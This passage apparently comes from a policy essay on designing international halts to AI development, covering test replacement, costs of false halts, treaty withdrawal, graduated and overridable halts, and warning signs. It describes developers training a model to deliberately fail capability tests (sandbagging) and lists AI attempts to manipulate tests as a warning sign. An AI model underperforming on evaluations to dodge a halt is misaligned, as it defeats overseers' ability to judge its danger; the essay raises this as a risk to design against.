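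### Stale tests, false halts and ways out

Anthropic's experience with biology shows how quickly a fixed test can stop being useful, so the parties should fix the procedure for replacing tests rather than the tests themselves. The technical body could write new tests every six months and seal them like the predictions described earlier. It would also need a rule for adjusting the score that triggers a halt. The same model will score lower on a harder test, so a developer could cross the capability threshold without anyone noticing. Running each new test on a few older models would show how much to adjust the score.

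A developer facing a halt could also train its model to score lower on the test. The model would learn to fail at tasks that resemble the test networks while keeping the same skill elsewhere. Keeping the tests unpublished and checking the training records for signs of this make it harder, but neither fully prevents it, because a developer can guess roughly what a hacking test will contain.

Fixed rules also make some false halts certain. If the assessor tests 18 models a year and the rule wrongly stops 2% of safe ones, there will be about one false halt every three years. If each false halt costs $10 billion, the average cost is $3.6 billion a year. The rule is worth that cost if it prevents a $100 billion catastrophe at least once every 28 years, but the developer that has to pay the $10 billion won't agree.

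A state that dislikes the result can leave the agreement. Most arms treaties allow this in "extraordinary events", and Finke mentions that the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Only North Korea has used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI, which would be shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements that other researchers studied. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends, and an AI agreement could similarly keep a state under a halt bound until the halt ends. The state could still ignore the rule, but it would be breaking the treaty instead of leaving it, and other states could respond to it as a violation.

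Fixing the tests and consequences in advance moves the manipulation to the drafting stage. This is still an improvement, since the other side has more time to object. But a biased rule that nobody can change does more lasting damage than a biased decision about one model, so the agreement needs regular dates for revision.

### Automatic, graduated and overridable halts

The parties can make the consequence automatic without making it all-or-nothing. The table compares three ways to write it.

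| Consequence of a bad score | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, with no exceptions | Nobody can bargain after the result | One mistake stops everything, so states may refuse to sign or obey |
| Fixed steps, from closer monitoring to a full halt | Early mistakes cost little | Each step adds a new line to argue about, and the early steps may be too weak |
| Full halt that leaders can override by giving public reasons | Leaders can correct an obvious mistake | A powerful government may not mind the criticism |

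Graduated steps reduce the cost of false triggers. Suppose a first bad score leads only to a 30-day slowdown costing $1 billion, and a full halt follows only if the model also fails a second, different test. With the same 18 models and 2% error rate, false triggers would cost less than half a billion dollars a year instead of $3.6 billion if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. Real tests share some mistakes, so the saving would be smaller. The disadvantage is that work on a dangerous model could continue for an extra month, so the first step should stop the riskiest work, such as using the model to train its successor.

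Amodei has proposed a step of this kind, under which, Nolan reports, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. A waiting period is simpler than a capability finding because it applies whether or not anyone has shown the model to be dangerous. But somebody still has to decide what counts as "significantly more powerful". According to Johnson, Amodei also suggested that Congress could let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. That would bring back the discretion that a fixed rule removes, and a president could pressure the centre.

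The clearest case for graduated steps between states comes from Shlomit Wagman (2026), who argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. If these signs show a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before any model has the ability. Possible signs include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress in biology or hacking, and unusual increases in computing power.

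Wagman is right that both governments have more reason to agree on avoiding catastrophe than on values or a pace of development. But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" are as open to dispute as "dramatically" in Karnofsky's tripwires. Some signs are also easier for a rival to check than others. Inspectors could measure an increase in computing power from outside, but only people inside the company can see how much research its AI does by itself. The governments could first attach a number and a consequence to each measurable sign, and treat the others as reasons to test a model sooner.

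Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides do better by complying. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. That body puts countries that fall short on a public "grey list", which makes banks and investors wary of them. A study by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund found that listing reduced capital inflows by about 7.6% of a country's output on average. An AI agreement could include a similar public list of states that missed a deadline or ignored a halt. The list would probably work well against smaller countries that want foreign data centres and much less well against the United States or China, which investors can't easily avoid.

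Domestic politics is an obstacle too. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that American companies have not agreed whether "pacing" should refer to capabilities, computing power or resource allocation. Leicht warns that nearly as much risk would remain if even one major developer stayed out, and that antitrust law might stop companies from coordinating. Singer expects China's opposition could soften if its own developers find signs of catastrophic risk in their models. That would be a good time to settle the rules, provided the Chinese models were not yet close to the threshold.

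An override can make a strict rule easier to accept, because governments know they can escape an absurd result. The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government does best to delegate monetary policy to a strict central bank that it can overrule if it accepts some penalty. The penalty gives the rule force, and the override allows a response to extreme events. Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has had a similar power to give the central bank a written order, which the minister must publish at once, but no minister has ever used it.

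To override a halt, the head of government could be required to sign the order personally, name the finding it rejects and publish the reasons. The override could expire after 60 days. Publicity would restrain a Canadian minister more than a Chinese or American president, so the agreement would need a penalty that works in every country. It could let all other members resume training for as long as the override lasts, so that a leader who overrode a halt would lose the protection of having rivals paused too. This risks several states starting to train at once, so the threat would work best against a government that expected its rivals to catch up.
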